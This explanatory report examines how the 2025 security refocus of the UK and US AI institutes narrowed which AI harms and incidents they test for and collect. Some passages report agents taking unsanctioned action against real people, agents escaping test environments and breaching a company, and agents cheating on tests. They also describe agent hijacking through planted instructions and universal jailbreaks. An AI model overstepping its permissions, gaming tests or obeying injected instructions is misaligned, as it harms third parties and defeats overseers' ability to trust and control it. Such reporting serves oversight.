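# How the 2025 security refocus of the UK and US AI institutes affects which AI incidents they collect

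## What are the two institutes, and how does a government learn of an AI incident?

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises officials on their risks. Both governments announced these bodies in November 2023 as AI Safety Institutes. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and had changed its name again by October 2026. Both now describe their work mainly in terms of national security, crime and public safety. This leaves it unclear who learns about other harms, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice or a hiring tool marking down women. How much the change reduced incident collection depends on what the two bodies collected before it, and evidence from 2023 and 2024 suggests that they collected very few incident reports.

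### The UK institute

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched the UK institute on 2 November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government had formed earlier that year, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the technology policy ministry. The government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, said the institute would test new models before and after release and explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

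The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four areas for the first tests:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning how far a model helps someone to commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire a weapon;
- societal impacts, which took in psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards against people determined to break them;
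- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

The department defined AI safety just as broadly. Its definition covered physical, psychological and economic harms, whether deliberate or accidental, to individuals and to nations. It clearly included both a person hurt by a chatbot's advice and the victim of a cyber-attack. The same paper used "AI security" much more narrowly, to mean protecting AI systems themselves from attackers.

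Despite this breadth, the institute had no powers. The department wrote that the institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. It depended on AI companies for access to their models, which the companies had only pledged to give. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024).

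The UK government was also somewhat ambivalent about social harms from the start. In 2023 ministers included misinformation, bias and discrimination in the institute's remit, but the government wrote in its introduction to that year's Bletchley summit that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with them.

### The US centre

The US AI Safety Institute (here called the US centre, because it has dropped the word "institute") began in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in the press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first tasks were to develop standards for model safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers environments where they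 could evaluate emerging risks and "address known impacts". The law firm Akin Gump, in *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed mitigating algorithmic discrimination among the centre's specialities.

In May 2024 the Commerce Department published a strategy for the centre with three goals: advancing the science of AI safety, spreading its practices, and supporting institutions and coordination around it (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described the centre's concerns as a spectrum that included national security, public safety and individual rights. Like the UK institute, the centre offered guidance that companies could ignore.

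In July 2024, almost a year before its first renaming, the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued its first draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The guidance covered only the risk that people would deliberately use large general-purpose models to cause harm, for instance to develop biological weapons, attack computer networks or produce child sexual abuse material. The institute acknowledged that bias, discrimination and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) were important, but left them out and referred developers to other guidelines. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, objected that attackers can and do exploit a model's biases, so a misuse framework that ignores bias will work poorly even against misuse.

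### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. In 2023, for example, an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media, and the US stock market dipped briefly before experts exposed the fake (Dixon and Frase, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2024). Official definitions can be wider. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes events to which an AI system contributes only indirectly, and the harm may be psychological or a violation of rights. The harm may also build up across many people, as systemic discrimination does, without any single dramatic event.

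A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but does not cause one. A fair example is Tessa, a chatbot on healthy eating that the US National Eating Disorders Association took down in 2023 after reports that it was giving bad advice. Dixon and Frase say the advice could have harmed people who came for help, but they don't say it did. If someone followed the advice and fell ill, the episode would count as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has a similar category, the "AI hazard", which techUK's *OECD incident report* describes as an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

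Misuse is harm caused by a person using an AI system for a harmful purpose, such as generating sexual images of a real woman without her consent. Malfunction is harm caused by the system's own failure, with no attacker and no harmful intent by the user. For example, an AI tool might invent a detail while summarising a patient's notes, leading a doctor who trusts the summary to prescribe the wrong treatment.

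A mandate built around attackers and criminals covers misuse far more easily than malfunction, but the line between the two is blurry. NIST suggested one possible way to sort its generative AI risks, which puts harmful bias and dangerous recommendations under malfunction, and a user's over-reliance on a chatbot or emotional entanglement with it under "misuse by humans". Most people would hesitate to call a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot misuse. NIST also noted that some risks belong in several groups.

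The recipient is the public body that receives the report. For a crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, this is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. Much of the difficulty is that for many harms from general-purpose AI, there is no obvious public body to report to.

### Four ways to find out

A government learns of incidents most dependably when the law requires companies to report them. The law specifies which events a company must report, usually to a government agency, and a company that fails to report may face a penalty. Dixon and Frase found in March 2024 that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting for AI incidents, and that the United States had no significant legislative effort to do so. They based their case for mandatory reporting partly on American healthcare, where voluntary reporting had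 missed incidents and produced records that analysts could not compare.

Governments also rely on voluntary disclosure by companies, researchers and members of the public. A 2023 British government paper on safety practices for frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) took this approach. According to the law firm Wiggin's *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*, many of the practices involved developers reporting their risk assessments, mitigation measures and vulnerabilities to government authorities. Such information often does not concern an incident. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs channels through which developers exchange information on exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information sharing, incident reporting and incident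 response* distinguishes this work from mandatory incident reporting, in which the Forum has no part.

Testing lets a government find a problem itself, sometimes before the public can use the model. Testers might discover that a model will help write malicious software, or that it gives worse answers about one group of people than about another. Such results are evidence of what could happen, but they don't show whether a particular teenager has received dangerous advice. DSIT allowed for this limit in the British founding paper, where it expected to run some of its societal tests after release, "drawing from usage data and incident reporting". The testers would therefore have needed a source of incident reports.

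Finally, officials can monitor the press, court cases and complaints. In practice, volunteers and private organisations were doing most of this monitoring for AI. The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports sent in by the public, had linked 2,813 reports to 547 separate incidents by September 2023, according to Dixon and Frase. A similar collection, the AIAAIC Repository, held more than 1,100 entries on incidents and controversies by July 2023. The two used different classifications, so nobody could simply combine them. Such databases also depend on what journalists cover, so they usually miss incidents that seldom make the news, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a distressing conversation with a chatbot.

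The table sets out what each body had of these four before 2025.

| Way of learning | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | None; DSIT planned information-sharing on a voluntary basis | None |
| Voluntary disclosure | Company pledges of access to models; a process for the public to report harms, as an idea only | Draft guidance asking developers to gather information about misuse of their own models |
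| Own testing | Its main work, with societal impacts among the planned subjects | Testing of advanced models, as part of the May 2024 strategy |
| Monitoring of press, courts and complaints | No known system | No known system |

### Was there a channel to close?

The UK institute came closest, on paper, to having a public reporting process. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed "a clear process for academia and the broader public to report harms and vulnerabilities" as something its approaches to improving the flow of information "could include". It said the institute would support setting up such a process, but did not promise to run one. The department also admitted that developers lacked clear channels for sharing information with government.

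Some months later, in *AI incident reporting*, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no effective incident-reporting system in the UK's plans for AI before the general election of July 2024. He wrote that DSIT, the institute's parent department, had no central, up-to-date picture of incidents as they emerged. The blind spots he listed were discrimination by general-purpose models, agents that pursue unintended aims, failures in public services, disinformation campaigns, and harm from AI companions and therapists. Some regulators would collect some reports, but he expected them to miss the new kinds of harm. He proposed using incident reports, which nobody was yet gathering, to give the AI Safety Institute early warning of larger dangers. Shaffer Shane was campaigning for a new system and had reason to stress the gap, but his account fits the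 founding paper, in which public reporting was only a suggestion.

The US record is more direct, provided NIST's own work is kept separate from that of the centre inside it. The two are easy to confuse because NIST released documents from both on 26 July 2024, as *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) recounts. The generative AI profile came from NIST itself, not the centre, and listed NIST's AI Innovation Lab as the contact. It covered twelve risks, including harmful bias, and the working group behind it had taken incident disclosure as one of its four main subjects. In the profile, NIST wrote: "Formal channels do not currently exist to report and document AI incidents." The centre's document, a draft on misuse, advised developers to collect and respond to information about misuse after releasing a model, which left the collecting to the companies.

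On 6 September 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), sent the centre four recommendations on its draft guidelines. One of them, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), was to include an incident-reporting mechanism to track misuse after deployment. The request concerned the content of the guidelines, so on its own it proves little about what the centre was running. But it came six weeks after NIST stated that no formal channels existed, and together they make it unlikely that the centre had a working channel.

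The centre published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) in January 2025. By then, incident reporting was a small part of the guidance. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* asked the centre to extend the reporting to security incidents, "not only confirmed misuse events", and called for a separate document on misalignment and loss of control. The centre's guidance on reporting was therefore about misuse even before the renaming.

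Companies may have told either institute about incidents privately, but neither country appears to have had a general channel for reports of chatbot harm, discrimination and misuse. The 2025 refocus therefore narrowed what a future channel would collect rather than closing an existing one. Britain lost a proposal, while the US centre had already set bias aside in its own guidance. Testing is the exception, because a change of remit can take effect at once. When an institute stops testing for a kind of harm, the government loses evidence it could gather without waiting for reports.

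## What did Britain change in 2025, and what reaches its institute now?

The UK institute had no incident reporting channel in 2025, so the renaming could directly affect only the harms it tested for and studied. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it to Parliament in a written statement and in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee. The announcement, statement and letter share much of their wording but are inconsistent about whether anything had changed. The institute still used the new name in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November 2026 (AI Security Institute, 2026).

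### What Kyle put in, left out and kept

*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government's announcement of 14 February, said the institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were chemical and biological weapons developed with AI's help, AI-assisted cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team in the institute would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, and its subjects would include how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

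All of these examples are misuse, and several were already in the institute's remit. The 2023 founding paper put cyber-crime and weapons first on its list for testing. The criminal misuse team and the prominence of child sexual abuse were new.

Officials also wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle repeated this in his letter and said that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on the safe adoption of AI. He did not explain what work on freedom of speech the institute would give up, and the institute's founding paper had no heading for it. The nearest subjects in the paper were disinformation, manipulation and effects on democracy, and the institute has continued to publish research on all three.

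Kyle did not mention several other harms from the 2023 list, including privacy, psychological effects and manipulation, so he neither assigned them to the institute nor removed them from its remit. Most of the institute's later work on social harms concerns these unmentioned harms.

Kyle also kept one risk that does not depend on criminals. In both the statement and the letter of 24 February, he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, a 2025 review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for its warning that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The announcement of 14 February had no equivalent passage. In the *Fortune* article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) concluded from the announcement that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on AI "running amok". That was a fair reading of the announcement,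 but Kyle's statement and letter contradict it. They give the institute grounds to examine an AI agent that misbehaves when nobody has attacked it or asked it to do harm.

### Had bias ever been a priority?

The documents differ on whether the institute's work changed. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle (2025) used the same future tense as the announcement, writing that the institute "will not focus" on issues such as bias, and said the change brought the government into line with what the public expected of such a body. This suggests a decision to stop or avoid something. His written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), suggests on its own that only the name was new. In it, he told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and that the team's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias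 and discrimination".

Kyle's statement to Parliament was also oddly narrow about bias. Read literally, it meant only that the institute was not an arbiter of fairness, a role nobody had proposed for it. Testers can measure whether a model gives worse medical answers about women than about men without ruling on what counts as discrimination in general.

When journalists asked, a spokesperson for his department went further and told the British technology news site UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute".

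This is hard to defend as an account of the institute's mandate. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed bias and discrimination for early tests and suggested that the institute's researchers might develop ways to analyse training data for bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, was joining to lead its work on societal impacts. That month it also described its approach to testing, citing a government paper that treated societal impacts as one of three main areas of risk.

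The department's claim is more accurate as an account of what the institute had produced. The AI Security Institute's blog goes back to February 2024, and no post from the year before the renaming has a title about bias or discrimination. The institute's first technical results, published in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and the strength of safeguards. The clearest exception is in its grants, where Meyer found that the institute had invited applications on subjects including AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services.

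The government had promised work on bias, but the institute had published little or none of it by February 2025. Kyle withdrew the promise, and his written statement to Parliament did not indicate that the government had made one.

### The critics and the replies

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" by the cut, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether anyone in government still planned to deal with these harms. In 2023 the department had named the Ada Lovelace Institute as one of the organisations whose work the societal tests would build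 on, so his employer had expected to have some part in the programme that was cut.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. He worried mainly about training data, arguing that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, the largest internet platforms would make those choices out of public view. AI Now, an American research institute, was more concerned about the new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. It saw this as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national-security uses of AI, which it considers dangerous in themselves.

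Kyle replied that the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start". The publications mostly support Hogarth's description of what his staff did, and the founding paper supports Birtwistle's description of what the government had said it would do. Kyle's assurance is the weakest of these claims, because he made it while announcing a new team and ruling out a subject that the founding paper had included.

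Birtwistle's question about who would take over got only a partial answer. Meyer had asked the government a similar question and had received no reply when he published. Ten days later Kyle named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but he described it as support for people developing remedies. He did not say that the challenge or anyone else would record cases.

### What the institute has studied since

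In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science with both peaceful and harmful uses, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, "societal resilience" and "human influence". Ministers had mentioned neither of the last two in February. Their inclusion contradicts Meyer's earlier claim that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks".

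The agenda described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. Researchers would track how businesses and individuals use AI and look for large-scale problems, including over-reliance on AI systems, unstable markets, job losses and health risks from unreliable answers. The human influence team would study manipulation, deception and the one-sided emotional bonds that people form with chatbots. It also planned to test whether asking an AI model for advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. An unsafe answer to a health question is a malfunction, so the agenda goes well beyond the examples in Kyle's texts.

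Two months later, the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* introduced its societal resilience team, whose job was to monitor how people use advanced AI in practice and send the government assessments of the risks. The institute wrote that widely available chatbots had "influenced young people toward self-harm and dangerous behaviours". It chose emotional dependence as one of four priorities, alongside over-reliance on AI in critical services, fraud and crime, and instability in the financial system.

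The AI Security Institute published some results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Researchers also followed a Reddit forum about AI companions with more than two million users. During one outage of the companion service, posting rose to over 30 times its normal hourly rate, and many users described symptoms resembling withdrawal, such as anxiety and disturbed sleep. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so the forum can't be used to estimate how common such dependence is.

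The same report covered politics. The institute surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about the 2024 general election in the week before the vote. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. In other experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

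The institute returned to studying persuasion in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Five of the eight authors were affiliated with the institute, including Summerfield, and several also worked at Oxford. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, and by 8.2 points more than members of the public did.

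The researchers then tried to close the gap. They coached the debaters with the system that had beaten them, but AI still came out about four points ahead. When they limited AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This suggests that much of AI's strength came from how much information it could produce and how quickly. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

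On a smaller scale, the AI Security Institute reported in April 2026 that the way users phrase their messages affects a model's sycophancy, or how readily it agrees with or flatters them. In June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

The institute therefore still studies social harms that its ministers did not list, some of them in depth. It has presented most of them as security issues. The research agenda linked emotional bonds to manipulation, and research on influence to cyber-attacks that work by deceiving employees. It also linked AI's ability to deceive people to loss of control. Hackenburg and colleagues cited scams, disinformation and AI systems that might mislead their own auditors as reasons for concern.

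Nobody at the institute seems to have made the same case for bias, although the Electronic Privacy Information Center had argued in 2024 that attackers exploit it. None of the six areas in the agenda concerns discrimination, and no post on the blog up to 26 October 2026 is about it. Kyle's instruction is the simpler explanation, but the trends report suggests another possible reason. It covers only social effects "closely coupled with capability progress", and bias doesn't obviously grow as models become more capable.

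The table compares the 2023 plan with Kyle's texts and the institute's published work.

| Harm | 2023 founding paper | Texts of February 2025 | Published work since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | Included | Included | Regular tests of new models |
| Fraud and other crime | Cyber-crime included | Included, with a new team | Tests of whether models assist criminals |
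| Loss of control | Included | Kept in the statement and letter | Tests of self-copying, sabotage and hidden abilities |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Included | Not mentioned | Large experiments |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Covered by "psychological impacts" | Not mentioned | Surveys, trials and a study of online forums |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | No blog post on the subject |

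### What incident information reaches the institute

Such research rarely identifies an incident. The survey shows how many people turn to chatbots for comfort, but not whether a chatbot harmed any of them. The institute learns of actual cases only if someone reports them to it or it comes across them itself.

The institute's own tests are its best-documented source of information, though they mostly reveal weaknesses rather than incidents. By December 2025 it had found a "universal jailbreak" for every system it had tested, meaning a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's protections against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute also searched over 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming, and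 found none. In 2026 its testing caused an incident when AI agents in a cyber exercise took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Such tests can reveal only what the testers look for or happen to notice. The institute has no programme on bias, so it is unlikely to discover that a model marks down job applicants by race, however often it tests that model for other faults.

The institute gets access to models through agreements with developers. The blog describes voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and societal resilience. The institute's short descriptions of these arrangements mention testing and research, but none mentions a commitment to report incidents. Companies may still report incidents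 privately. The institute has said it can't publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, so the public record may be incomplete.

AI developers still give the institute access to their models voluntarily. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that only Britain and the United States could examine the most advanced models before release. ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns* described the British arrangement as voluntary. By 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but only "following work with AI developers and the US government", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), which suggests that access to the newest models was not automatic.

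Developers also hold records of what people ask their models, which could reveal harms that no test would. The 2025 research agenda proposed analysing these records with developers and the police to understand criminal requests. For societal risks, the institute planned to combine its own data with interviews, case studies and field observation. This might reveal individual cases, but it is slower than receiving reports and depends on where researchers choose to look. The government's separate agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 involved information from users' conversations, though Meyer reported that its purpose was to help plan for changes in the workforce.

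The institute works closely with the NCSC, but the published work concerns shared expertise more than reports of specific incidents. They collaborate on scenarios for AI-assisted attacks and on tests of safeguards. In September 2025 they explored whether the disclosure schemes used for software flaws could also work for AI safeguards. Under such schemes, an outsider who discovers a flaw normally tells the company that can fix it. If the NCSC hears of a cyber-attack involving AI, it may well consult the institute, but neither the February documents nor the research agenda describes a routine for passing on such reports. Tech.eu reported that in October 2026 the government was still working with both bodies on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

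Beyond these contacts, the institute depends on what others disclose. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines recent cases of AI agents breaking out of test environments. It says the public learned of these cases only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the firms that agents had breached, and government evaluators. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI notified the EU authorities. GovAI uses the case to show that even places with reporting laws have gaps.

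Britain appears to have no comparable duty to report to its institute. In November 2026 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as a gap in British policy, along with the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models. Ministers were by then preparing legislative changes and new arrangements for incident response, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), published the month before. Other regulators have their own contacts with developers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told Reuters that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic and was monitoring the hacking incidents. The statement, as quoted by ITPro, did not mention sharing what the office learned with the institute.

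The public also appears to have no channel for reporting incidents to the institute. The department floated a public reporting process in 2023, but no post on the institute's blog between February 2024 and October 2026 announces it. A parent whose child has received dangerous advice from a chatbot therefore has no evident way to report it to the institute, even though the institute employs a team to study that problem.

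## What did the United States change in 2025 and 2026?

Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, renamed the US centre and gave it six tasks on 3 June 2025. The tasks concern security, standards and competition with other countries. Unlike Kyle, who named a subject that the UK institute would drop, Lutnick did not rule out work on other harms, but he did not assign any to the centre either. The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", but its tasks stayed almost the same.

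### Lutnick's six tasks

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", without giving an example, and promised that AI systems would still meet national security standards.

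The first task is to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry develop voluntary standards. In 2023 the department had also asked for standards on safety and on authenticating AI-generated content.

The second task matters most for what the centre can learn. The centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", but he may have wanted to discourage work on speculative dangers, such as future systems escaping human control. The limit to national security, more than the word "demonstrable", excludes chatbot harms and discrimination. Both are well documented, but few people would call a biased hiring tool a threat to national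 security. The phrase "such as" allows other risks, but only if they also bear on national security.

Two of the centre's six tasks concern foreign technology. One is to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and track how widely people adopt foreign systems. The other is to search adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors, which are hidden ways of getting into or controlling a system. Lutnick mentioned "covert, malicious behavior" only in this second task. None of the six refers to an American AI agent that deceives its own operator, although in his introduction he spoke more generally of finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from the US and abroad.

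The fifth task is to work on evaluations with other parts of government. Lutnick named the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. He named no agency whose main job is consumer protection or civil rights.

Finally, the centre is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick did not say whether foreign requirements to report AI incidents, such as the European Union's, would count as burdensome.

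He did not mention incident reports at all. The table compares his statement with Kyle's texts of four months earlier.

| Harm | British texts, February 2025 | US statement, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Included | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Kept in the statement and letter | Not mentioned |
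| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The US list is narrower than the British one even on misuse, since it omits child sexual abuse material, which the centre's 2024 draft guidance had covered. The US text is less restrictive on bias, however, because Lutnick's statement does not bar the centre's staff from studying biased models, though they would struggle to justify the work under any of his six tasks.

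In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. This exclusion was explicit, but it concerned NIST's general guidance. According to a NIST (2026) presentation on 27 March 2026, the revised framework was still to come.

### What the centre has done under this remit

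The same presentation listed five focus areas for the centre:

- spreading the use of AI through the US economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

Secure deployment comes closest to preventing harm to the public. The other four concern economic or strategic advantage, and an incident affecting a single user would have little bearing on them.

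The centre tests for more than this list suggests. It measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and tests models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. It evaluates Chinese models, including for political slant. It also tests for agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker.

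To study hijacking, the centre built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files generated by language models. It later added an automated system that searches for attacks and repeatedly improves them, which shows how much effort an attacker would need to exploit each model. NIST said that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt. The centre has also published research on agents that cheat in tests to get higher scores. Cheating needs no outside attacker, so the centre still studies models' own misbehaviour despite its security remit.

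Another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, handles the wider social effects of AI. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme helps organisations evaluate the good and bad effects of their own systems. NIST did not describe the programme as a way to collect incidents.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the official release, which EIN Presswire reposted as *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, government staff could evaluate models before and after they were released. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre chairs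 and which includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements with the centre, so five large developers now give it early access, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the expansion and said the centre had the expertise to evaluate safety and national security risks, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

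The agreements "support information-sharing", which could include news of incidents, but the announcement did not mention incident reports. The centre did not issue its advice on what developers should report until October. Testing models after release could also reveal faults that earlier tests missed. However, the stated purpose is to assess capabilities and national security risks, so testers would probably find a chatbot's dangerous medical advice only by accident.

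The public might not hear of such a discovery either, because some of the centre's agreements provide for sharing results confidentially with developers. In July 2026, NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the centre had published assessments of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro but had revealed little about how it evaluates models.

### A weaker position from June 2026

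Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presented the May agreements as part of a change of direction by the administration. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, rather than the centre, in charge of a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

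Trump did not name the centre in the order. He required the three agencies only to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. This may be less of a demotion than it looks, since Lutnick had put the centre in charge of unclassified evaluations only. But the order also gave the Treasury the lead in setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate vulnerability reports across agencies. NDTV reported that the Commerce Department was taking part but the centre was not. Information about some of the flaws most relevant to the centre's security remit was therefore set to go elsewhere.

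That month the centre also lost its director, Chris Fall, after three months in the job. His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. NIST's director took over temporarily. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* proposes giving the centre a basis in law, and one argument for doing so is that the centre has little protection from such upheaval.

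The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports in June that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The centre did publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, so any such order does not seem to have covered Chinese models. If it covered American ones, the public would lose one of its few independent sources of evidence about their faults.

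### Retreat or continuity?

Commentators disagreed in 2025 about whether the first renaming had changed much. In an opinion article published a month after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao (2025) thought the government had turned away from reducing long-term risks and holding companies accountable to the public, and now put innovation, speed and global competition first.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His group's response, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted him as saying that the centre's focus on evaluations and security flaws showed that the administration wanted innovation and security together. Carson was more concerned about whether Congress would give the centre enough money and authority.

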